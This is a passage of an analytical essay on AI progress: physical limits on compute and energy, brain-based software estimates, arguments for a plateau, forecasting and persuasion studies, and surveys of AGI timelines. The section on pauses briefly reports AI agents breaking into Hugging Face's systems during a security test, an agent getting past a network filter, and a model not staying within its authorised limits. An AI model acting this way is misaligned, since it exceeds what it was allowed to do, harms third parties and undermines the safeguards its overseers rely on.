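| Year | World electricity | Data centres, growing 14% a year | 30% of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3,200 GW | 55 GW | 970 GW |
| 2036 | 4,700 GW | 240 GW | 1,400 GW |
| 2046 | 6,800 GW | 930 GW | 2,000 GW |

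Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If each uses one kilowatt, including cooling and the rest of the server, together they draw 20 GW, or 0.6% of the world's electricity. Forethought put AI's share at 0.1–0.3% in early 2025 and allows for it to grow a hundredfold, so some of that growth may already have happened.

Supplying AI with 2,000 GW in 2046 would take more than half of the growth in world electricity over the two decades to 2046. That is the output of about 2,000 large nuclear reactors, compared with about 400 operating now. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the buildings and equipment would cost about $76 trillion, or roughly two-thirds of current annual world output. The buildings would hold about two billion chips, which owners would have to replace about every five years. Shortages already slow construction, and the IEA's *Key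 questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows delays of up to about six years for items such as transformers and transmission lines.

Two billion chips at the CMOS limit would have about 20,000 times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. In 2036, 240 GW of chips 36 times as efficient as the H100 would have about 430 times the 2025 total. At its recent pace of 5x a year, training compute for the largest models would grow nearly ten-million-fold in ten years. A single run could use a larger share of the world's chips, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. Growth in training compute therefore has to slow well before 2036 unless the world builds power plants and chip factories much faster than it ever has.

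### If robots do the building

AI could itself speed up construction. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. This expands the physical economy only moderately, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Further growth then depends on robots.

*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* calculates how fast an economy run by robots could grow. It starts from the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If solar panels have a payback time of one year, their number can grow at a continuous rate of at most 100% a year, or a doubling about every eight months. With present technology, solar power and no human labour, the whole economy could double about every 17 months. At that rate, the world's electricity supply would grow from 3,200 GW to 60,000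 GW in about six years, compared with more than 80 years at the present growth rate of 3.6% a year.

The essay then describes a much lighter solar power system, with panels built to last one year instead of 25. The system would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days, and the energy supply could double in ten days to a month even after allowing for factories and transport. The design relies on abundant robot labour and on a type of solar cell that nobody has yet deployed at scale. The doubling estimate covers only energy. AI also needs chips and robots, and the essay acknowledges that their longer supply chains might grow more slowly.

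Materials and land set the next limits. Covering all the world's land with these solar panels would yield about 6 million GW. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100,000 GW, and tin at around 1 million GW. Covering all that land would also take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, but known resources are only 1.5 billion tonnes.

Forethought allows for a 3,000-fold increase in energy supply from Earth-based solar power. If the baseline is today's electricity supply, that is nearly 10 million GW, more than the essay's panels would produce if they covered all the land on Earth. Covering 1% of the land, an area about the size of Texas and France combined, would yield 60,000 GW. If AI used 30% of that, it would have about 900 times as much power as in 2025, an increase of about three orders of magnitude rather than Forethought's five.

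Sunlight is also a hard limit for an economy that stays on Earth. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) put the sunlight reaching Earth at about 8,600 times humanity's present energy use. By their formula, energy use would reach that level in 300 years at 3% annual growth and in 60 years at 15%. The 60-year figure is too short because 15% is the growth rate of data centres, which account for only about 0.3% of energy use. At that rate, data centres alone would take about a century to reach the limit.

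Waste heat would become a problem long before then if the energy came from nuclear power. Releasing heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would eventually warm the planet by about 2°C, counting feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. That much heat is about 60 times humanity's energy use today. Solar panels add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway.

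### The brain as evidence of better software

The case for large software gains rests mainly on how little computing people seem to need to learn. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power and consulted more than 30 experts. His summary for Open Philanthropy says that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain. One H100 chip performs about that many. At that rate, a person's learning from birth to adulthood takes about 10^24 FLOP, the same total as Cotra's lifetime anchor.

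The largest training runs of 2025 used about 10^26 FLOP, or 100 times the computation a brain does in a lifetime. The resulting models know far more facts than any person does, but still lack some abilities that people acquire in a single lifetime. If a brain can acquire those abilities with 10^24 operations, there may be software that could do the same. The economic consequences would be large, because at the 2023 prices above, a chip running software as good as the brain's would cost about 75 cents an hour.

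The comparison doesn't prove that such software is achievable. If the brain's true figure is 100 times higher than Carlsmith's, a lifetime of learning takes as much compute as the largest runs of 2025, and the gap disappears. Evolution has also shaped how a newborn's brain learns, and developers may need a great deal of compute to find an equally good starting point. Even if 10^15 operations a second are enough for some program, developers would still have to work out how to write or train it.

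Forethought assumes that AI at the level of the best humans will initially take 10^29 FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude more than a human brain uses in a lifetime. It based that figure on the assumption that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If training compute grows 5x a year, the largest runs of 2026 would use only about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 200 times less. If that were enough to match the best humans, the gap to the brain would be under three orders of magnitude. The total room for better software would fall from about 12 orders of magnitude to about 10, because AI would start closer to the same ceiling.

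### Guesses about learning beyond the brain

The other part of the software estimate is how much more efficiently AI could learn than the brain does. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* puts this at about 7 orders of magnitude, "with very wide uncertainty". That is the middle of a range from 4 to 10, which Tom Davidson and a colleague reached by estimating several possible improvements separately and combining them. One is better data, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Davidson estimated that this alone could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient. The high estimates for all the improvements added up to 12 orders of magnitude, which he cut to 10 in case some of them overlapped.

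In an online discussion of Davidson's paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a critic asked why better data couldn't bring gains of a factor of three thousand or three million. Landauer's limit can't be used to rule this out, because it sets a minimum energy per operation and doesn't limit how much a system learns from each one. Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than his simulations showed. For the least certain items, he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess.

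He still thinks the exercise is somewhat informative, because his interviews could have turned up no important ways to improve on the brain but turned up several. That reasonably supports the claim that the brain is not the limit, but it is much weaker evidence that the limit is seven orders of magnitude above the brain rather than three or fifteen.

### Adding up the room

The table combines the three parts. The low figure for chips and power is the hundredfold increase from the 2046 scenario above, and the low figure for chip efficiency applies if CMOS remains the standard technology.

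| Part | Forethought's estimate | Range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 9–15 | How far learning can improve on the brain |
| More efficient chips | 6 | 2–6 | Whether a new technology replaces CMOS |
| More chips and power, on Earth | 5 | 2–5 | How much land and electricity AI gets |
| Total, in orders of magnitude | 23 | 13–26 | – |

Software contributes the most uncertainty. If the three parts vary independently, each one's share of the variance is proportional to the square of its range, so software accounts for about 60%. If software's true range is 5 to 20, as Davidson's critic might argue, its share rises to 90%.

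Capturing all the Sun's output with collectors in space would add another nine orders of magnitude, bringing Forethought's total to 32. The Sun's output is well known, so the uncertainty is whether anyone would build the collectors. Nine orders of magnitude is 30 doublings, which would take 43 years at one doubling every 17 months, so the collectors don't affect a 20-year forecast unless industry grows much faster than that.

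The three parts also become available at different speeds. Developers can use better software within months, while new chip factories take years to build. For a forecaster who expects a software-only intelligence explosion, the limit on software matters most, and it is the least certain number in the table. A forecaster who doubts such an explosion can expect the limits on chips and power, which are much better understood, to determine how fast AI advances over the next 20 years.

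### More computation, unknown capability

These figures don't show what an AI with 23 orders of magnitude more effective compute could do. Whitfill and colleagues measured a 2.8-fold increase in the time horizon with each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued, today's horizon of about a week would become nearly 400 million working years. This extrapolation is meaningless because the measurements covered only about four orders of magnitude.

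Effective compute becomes hard to define over so many orders of magnitude. A software gain of 12 orders of magnitude means that a new method matches what today's methods would achieve with a trillion times more compute. Nobody has run today's methods at that scale, so nobody knows what they would achieve, and they might stop improving long before then. The benefit of extra compute also depends on the task. A program that already plays perfect draughts can't play better with more compute.

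## Whether progress levels off before the physical limits

Most technologies stop improving long before they reach a physical limit. Propeller airliners of the early 1950s cruised at around 500 km/h. Jets raised that to about 900 km/h by the end of the decade, and most airliners have flown at roughly that speed since. Concorde carried passengers at more than twice that speed from 1976, but airlines retired it in 2003 and have not replaced it.

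People who expect AI to "peak" can mean a slowdown, a plateau or a decline. In a slowdown, capability keeps rising at a lower rate, which postpones later milestones. In a plateau, it stops rising, as airliner speeds did after 1960, and AI never reaches the milestones above that level. In a decline, people lose an ability they once had, as happened with supersonic passenger travel. A decline is less likely for AI because anyone who holds a trained model can copy it. The best available AI would get worse only if its owners withdrew it or ran short of chips.

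### LeCun and Marcus on language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects language models to level off well short of human intelligence. He left Meta in November 2025, after 12 years as its chief AI scientist, to build "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he thinks language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

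LeCun says that predicting the next token works well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable. At an event in October 2026, he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, 2026).

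LeCun also compares how much data models and children learn from, with figures given in the Vietnamese article *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each has learned from about 60 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at two megabytes a second the child's eyes have sent the brain roughly 100 terabytes. But this count probably exaggerates how much children learn from vision, because what they see changes little from one moment to the next. Children born blind also learn to reason without any visual data.

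Since 2023 LeCun has made a more mathematical argument, that a language model's mistakes accumulate. If each token has a chance e of sending an answer off course, and the model can't recover, then

chance that an answer of n tokens is right = (1 − e)^n

LeCun's formula assumes that models can't recover from mistakes. With an error rate (e) of 1% per token, it predicts that a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. Recent results contradict that assumption. Chan and colleagues estimate that a researcher's working day is equivalent to about 500,000 tokens, so a 16-hour task takes about a million. To succeed at such a task half the time, a model would have to make fewer than one fatal mistake per million tokens, according to the formula. Models make mistakes much more often than that, so they must be correcting most of them.

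Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do badly on cases unlike their training data, and that reliable AI also needs explicit symbolic reasoning, as in ordinary computer programs. Language models have since solved open mathematical problems, whose solutions could not have been in the training data. This helped change the mind of the forecaster Robert de Neufville. In 2025 he thought language models probably could not produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he writes that this is "clearly no longer the case".

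Marcus has a stronger case on reliability, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success barely grew between March and October 2026. He can also reasonably claim that today's agents are partly the hybrids he recommended, since they write and run programs to check their work. But this is a weak reason to expect a plateau, because companies can keep adding whatever tools help.

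LeCun accepts that language models are good at coding and mathematics, which make up much of AI research. He could therefore be right about robots while AI still automates its own development. In that case, milestones that include physical work, such as high-level machine intelligence, would be delayed much more than a Superhuman AI Researcher. Automated researchers could also work on world models.

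### One S-curve after another

Both men's doubts rest on a common pattern in technology. A new method improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as researchers use up the easy gains. The usual reply is that the long-run trend in AI consists of several S-curves, with a new method taking over when the last one slows, as reinforcement learning did when pre-training stalled around 2024.

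Suppose each method multiplies AI's time horizon by 32, or five doublings, before leveling off. If a new method takes over every 20 months, the horizon doubles every four months on average. If the next one takes 40 months to arrive, the average doubling time rises to eight months, and if none arrives, progress stops. Anyone who extends the trend is therefore also predicting that researchers will keep finding new methods at the same pace.

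There is little evidence for that prediction. The switch to reasoning is one well-documented case, and a second change in training methods may have helped Anthropic in late 2025. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI researchers have always concentrated on popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and most researchers have now worked on the Transformer for nearly ten years despite its known limitations. The essay cites an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers.

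AI could weaken this effect by testing unfashionable ideas that no human researcher has time for, although those tests also need scarce chips. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep increasing rather than plateau permanently. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems.

### Learning from people without stopping at their level

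Another argument for a plateau is that language models learn from human work. A model trained to imitate people's writing should be about as good as the people who wrote it. Companies then refine the model using ratings from people, who reward answers they can recognise as good. On this view, progress should slow as AI approaches the best human work, because there is nothing better to copy.

Imitation alone can take a model somewhat further than this. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) showed that a model trained only on the chess games of weak players could play better than any of them. Different players make different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose is often better than any one player's choice. The gain disappears when everyone makes the same mistake, and averaging can't produce an idea that nobody has had.

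A model can improve much further if it learns from results instead of examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. Within three days it could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. The ceiling can be far above human ability, as it is in chess. Scott Alexander writes in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, an extra pawn for the human was enough to reverse the result. The best programs can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns.

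Formal mathematics offers the same kind of feedback. In a language such as Lean, software can check every step of a proof, so a model can learn from its own attempts at a problem without being given a human solution. DeepMind's AlphaProof trained this way and helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary English.

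This is good evidence against a general ceiling at human level, but it comes from fields where answers are easy to check. Where only people can judge the answers, a model can still write better ones than its raters could, because recognising good work is easier than producing it. But it will have trouble improving beyond what they can recognise. METR's finding that models grade philosophical arguments worse than people do is consistent with this limit.

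The boundary can move, because developers can train AI on anything that has a measurable outcome. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that forecasting companies give their AI snapshots of old news, have it predict events that have already happened, and repeat the exercise with different instructions. Slow outcomes are harder to use, because a company that has to wait five years to learn whether a strategy worked gets very few examples to train on.

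### Forecasting as a test of task ceilings

Even an AI with unlimited abilities can't do better than a task allows. Narayanan and Kapoor call the mistakes that no forecaster can avoid "irreducible error", and think that people are already close to this limit in many areas. In 2025 they made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A critic writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that both predictions are already wrong or soon will be.

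On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Over four months, hundreds of entrants had forecast outcomes such as the oil price and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Those whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest scored the most points. A developer in Texas built the winning system in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing.

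The cup is a weak test of the prediction. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and they competed as individuals. The scoring also favours whoever forecasts the most questions and updates most often, which is easy for a bot. For example, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions.

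Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals', where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
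| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that either team was better, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far holds, but the bots closed almost the whole gap in about a year. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027. If there is a ceiling near human level, the score should stay close to zero.

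The Forecasting Research Institute also found in July that AI had matched superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that a system can answer some of the questions from databases, such as whether one footballer would outscore another. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. A separate analysis, *The copier line*, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with prices on prediction markets. After correcting for multiple comparisons, it found 442 entries significantly worse than the market price and none significantly better. One model's forecasts followed the prices it had seen so closely that it may have been adjusting them slightly instead of making its own forecasts.

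Daniel Reeves argues in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that AI will become only slightly better than people at forecasting, because most events we want to predict are as chaotic as next month's weather. In a 2010 study of sports results and film revenues, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3–6%.

Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep matches unpredictable. He compares forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. In the sports data, the best forecasts improved on a 50% guess by 0.04 points, while professionals on Metaculus improve on it by 0.13, so world events leave more room for skill. He gives a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

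Alexander estimates, very roughly, that if a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that then happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54% to 62%. An AI could therefore be clearly superhuman at forecasting without making the future much easier to predict.

### Persuasion and the advantage of speed

The evidence on persuasion gives less support to the idea that people are already near the limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion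 compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

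The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Speed matters a lot in text conversations, at least, although Narayanan and Kapoor had thought this real human limitation irrelevant to most tasks. The researchers also stopped people from pasting in prepared text. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows simple tools of this kind, so a team with a good library of arguments might narrow the gap.

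None of this tests the prediction as they worded it. Changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and they had already dismissed an earlier study in which people gave up £20, on the grounds that people often donate to charity willingly. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, and nobody yet knows whether AI would do as well face to face or against a trusted friend. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that the best people tested were not near the limit for changing opinions by text, but getting someone to act against their own interests may be much harder.

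### When experiments set the pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects very powerful AI soon but thinks there are limits to how useful intelligence can be. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster a task would go if the people or machines doing it were smarter. The limits include the speed at which cells divide, the years that clinical trials take, and the lack of data that no one has collected yet.

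If a drug takes ten years to develop, and six of those years are spent waiting for experiments and trials, infinitely fast thinking would cut the total only to six years, making the work about 1.7 times as fast. But a more intelligent researcher could also choose better experiments. If better choices raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs.

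Allowing for both effects, Amodei thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, about a tenfold speed-up. The time that physical processes take therefore limits how fast each field can advance, but doesn't stop progress. This limit is weaker in AI research because the experiments run on computers, although large training runs still take months.

### When people stop it

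AI developers paused or delayed some of their own work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then spent two weeks without running the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and its *Path to Astra* says that it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. After an agent got past a network filter on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

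Amodei called for more in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of development across the industry, and seek global cooperation. Anthropic committed to allowing the evaluators and OpenAI promised to do the same, but slowing development would depend on agreement with competitors. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

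The clearest effect so far has been on releases. METR studied Anthropic from August to October, when these calls were strongest, and found the company still improving its models about twice as fast as before. Short pauses also delay progress only slightly. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause loses about a ninth of a doubling. The next large run may recover some of that, because new chips keep arriving during a pause and researchers can keep improving their methods in small experiments.

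A lasting limit would need rules that also bind competitors, and even those might only slow progress. If governments capped training runs at today's size and algorithms kept improving 3x a year, a run at the cap would have 243 times as much effective compute after five years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly without larger runs to test them on, but regulators would still have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady.

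A treaty or a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could stop chip production. Owners replace AI chips about every five years, so the world's AI computing power would then shrink within a few years rather than just level off. Existing models would remain, but fewer people could run them.

Most forecasts leave such events out. No trend line shows when governments will act, and a frightening forecast might itself persuade them to.

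## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms predict

People who forecast a date can allow for treaties, wars and unforeseen obstacles, which trend lines leave out. Several organisations therefore ask large groups when AI will reach a milestone and combine the answers. Their latest medians range from 2028 to 2098, and much of that spread comes from how the organisers worded the question and whom they asked.

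### Researchers' dates since 2016

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. It asks some when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and others when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. It tells both groups to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

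| Year of responses | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading journals and conferences. Of these, 1,714 answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of automating every occupation by 2037.

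AI Impacts collected its newest survey answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 replies. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was five years earlier than in the survey about a year before. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

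### The panel's 80% and its 2050

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that a majority of panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen if it did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the probability at 80%. For the year, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

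Multiplying the experts' two answers gives an unconditional chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% (0.8 × 50%) by 2050 and 60% (0.8 × 75%) by 2065. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is about 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065.

The result is only approximate, because the person who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to the other, as in this invented panel of three.

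| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| C | 99% | 90% | 89% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panellist believes 16%. Multiplying works if the panellists rank in the same order on both questions, so that whoever is more confident of AGI before 2100 also expects it sooner. The real panel's two rankings probably match more closely than the invented panel's, but confirming this would require the individual answers.

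### Metaculus and its drifting median

Anyone can enter a forecast on the platform Metaculus and revise it at any time. About 1,900 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To count as general AI, a single system must have general robotic skills and pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose it. Metaculus also has a question with easier criteria, about "weakly general" AI.

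In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put general AI about 50 years away. By February 2025 the median was April 2030, but by October 2025 it had moved later, to June 2033. It was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026, and October 2032 on Metaculus's own list of questions in July 2026. The median for weakly general AI also moved later, from December 2026 in a December 2024 copy of Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* to August 2028 in July 2026.

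These later dates could reflect time passing without general AI arriving, rather than forecasters becoming more pessimistic. In February 2025 they gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026. Someone who had since learned only that it had not arrived would have to drop that 25% and rescale the rest, which would move their median to the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5%, around 2033 or 2034. The July 2026 median is slightly earlier than that. However, the median moved to July 2032 within the first six months, too quickly for the passage of time to explain, so forecasters probably grew more cautious in 2025, then less so.

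### Chances within 5, 10 and 20 years

The table counts from the end of 2026. Few sources give chances for these exact dates, so figures marked "about" come from drawing a straight line between the points they do give. Where a source gives only a median, the table shows only whether the date falls before or after it.

| Source and date of answers | Milestone | Within 5 years (2031) | Within 10 years (2036) | Within 20 years (2046) |
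|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | About 20% | About 30% | Just under 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation | Under 10% | Just under 10% | About 15% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task | Under 50% | Under 50% | Over 50% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation | Under 50% | Under 50% | Under 50% |
| Panel's experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, by majority agreement | Under 20% | Under 20% | About 33% |
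| Panel's superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, by majority agreement | Under 40% | Under 40% | Just under 40% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | First general AI system | About 40% | About 60% | About 75% |

The Metaculus row uses the platform's most recent quartiles, October 2028 and June 2045. The chances in this row are the highest in the table, even though the question includes robotics. One likely reason is that a system can pass a fixed list of tests without meeting the panel's definition, which requires outperforming professionals in every occupation.

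In a smaller survey, more recent than any of these, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. These are shares of people rather than probabilities, so they don't belong in the table. If two-thirds of a group each think AGI is slightly more likely than not by a given date, the group's average probability could still be near 50%.

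The same researchers were less confident about how AI would reach AGI. Just over half said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five groups of experts, found that every group's estimates of the time until AGI had shortened in recent years. It concluded that none of the forecasts was reliable enough to rule AGI before 2030 in or out.

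### How wording moves the answer by decades

AI Impacts doesn't know why its 2023 survey gave dates so far apart for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116), but it offers several possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the gap between the task and occupation forecasts is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap. Respondents gave a 50% chance that every task could be automated by 2047, but only about a 15% chance for every occupation. Disruption alone would explain that difference only if they thought it about 70% likely to prevent such automation by then.

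The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or estimated when employers would adopt AI despite being told not to.

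Zvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that, taken literally, the answers mean machines would do everything better than people, including AI research, for two generations and still be unable to take over the last jobs. He suspects that respondents chose not to think too hard about this.

*When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports a median of 2073 for both wordings combined, a date that neither group gave. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead. In its range, researchers give full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

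The answer format also affects the forecast. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years in which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and the median was 17 years away. It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within fixed numbers of years, and the median was 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two equal weight. Using only one format could have produced a headline date of 2040 or 2057 from the same population.

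Both effects are larger than the five-year change between the last two surveys. But AI Impacts has barely changed its survey wording since 2016, so the shift towards earlier dates is better evidence than any of the dates.

The panel's answers are also hard to reconcile. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would affect society at least as much as agriculture did. Yet their medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians can differ, and AI might transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. Still, someone who saw only the first answer would think the experts expected much faster progress.

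### Questions that settle the wrong thing

A forecast applies only to its question's resolution criteria, which may not match what readers care about. A trader on the play-money market Manifold asked whether a system could meet Metaculus's criteria without deserving to be called AGI (*Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*). Traders put the chance at 76%, though only a handful had taken part. The criteria could also be too strict, since AI that did all office work but was clumsy with robots wouldn't meet them.

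The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by having its panel vote on whether AGI exists. But experts might take years to agree, especially if AI is brilliant at some work and poor at the rest. A forecaster who expects such a delay should give a later date for the vote than for AGI itself.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to a related question. It had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. Its report presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a forecaster who is certain that progress will fall between slow and moderate could still answer 60% and 40%, because they expect the panel to split that way. Those percentages would reflect expected disagreement among panellists, not the forecaster's own uncertainty.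 *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised the question, and the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

### Who replies, and how old the answers are

The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys of researchers fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never open the invitation. Senior researchers are also less likely to respond. In 2023, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

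Employees of the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts recruits from. This may make the survey's predicted dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies.

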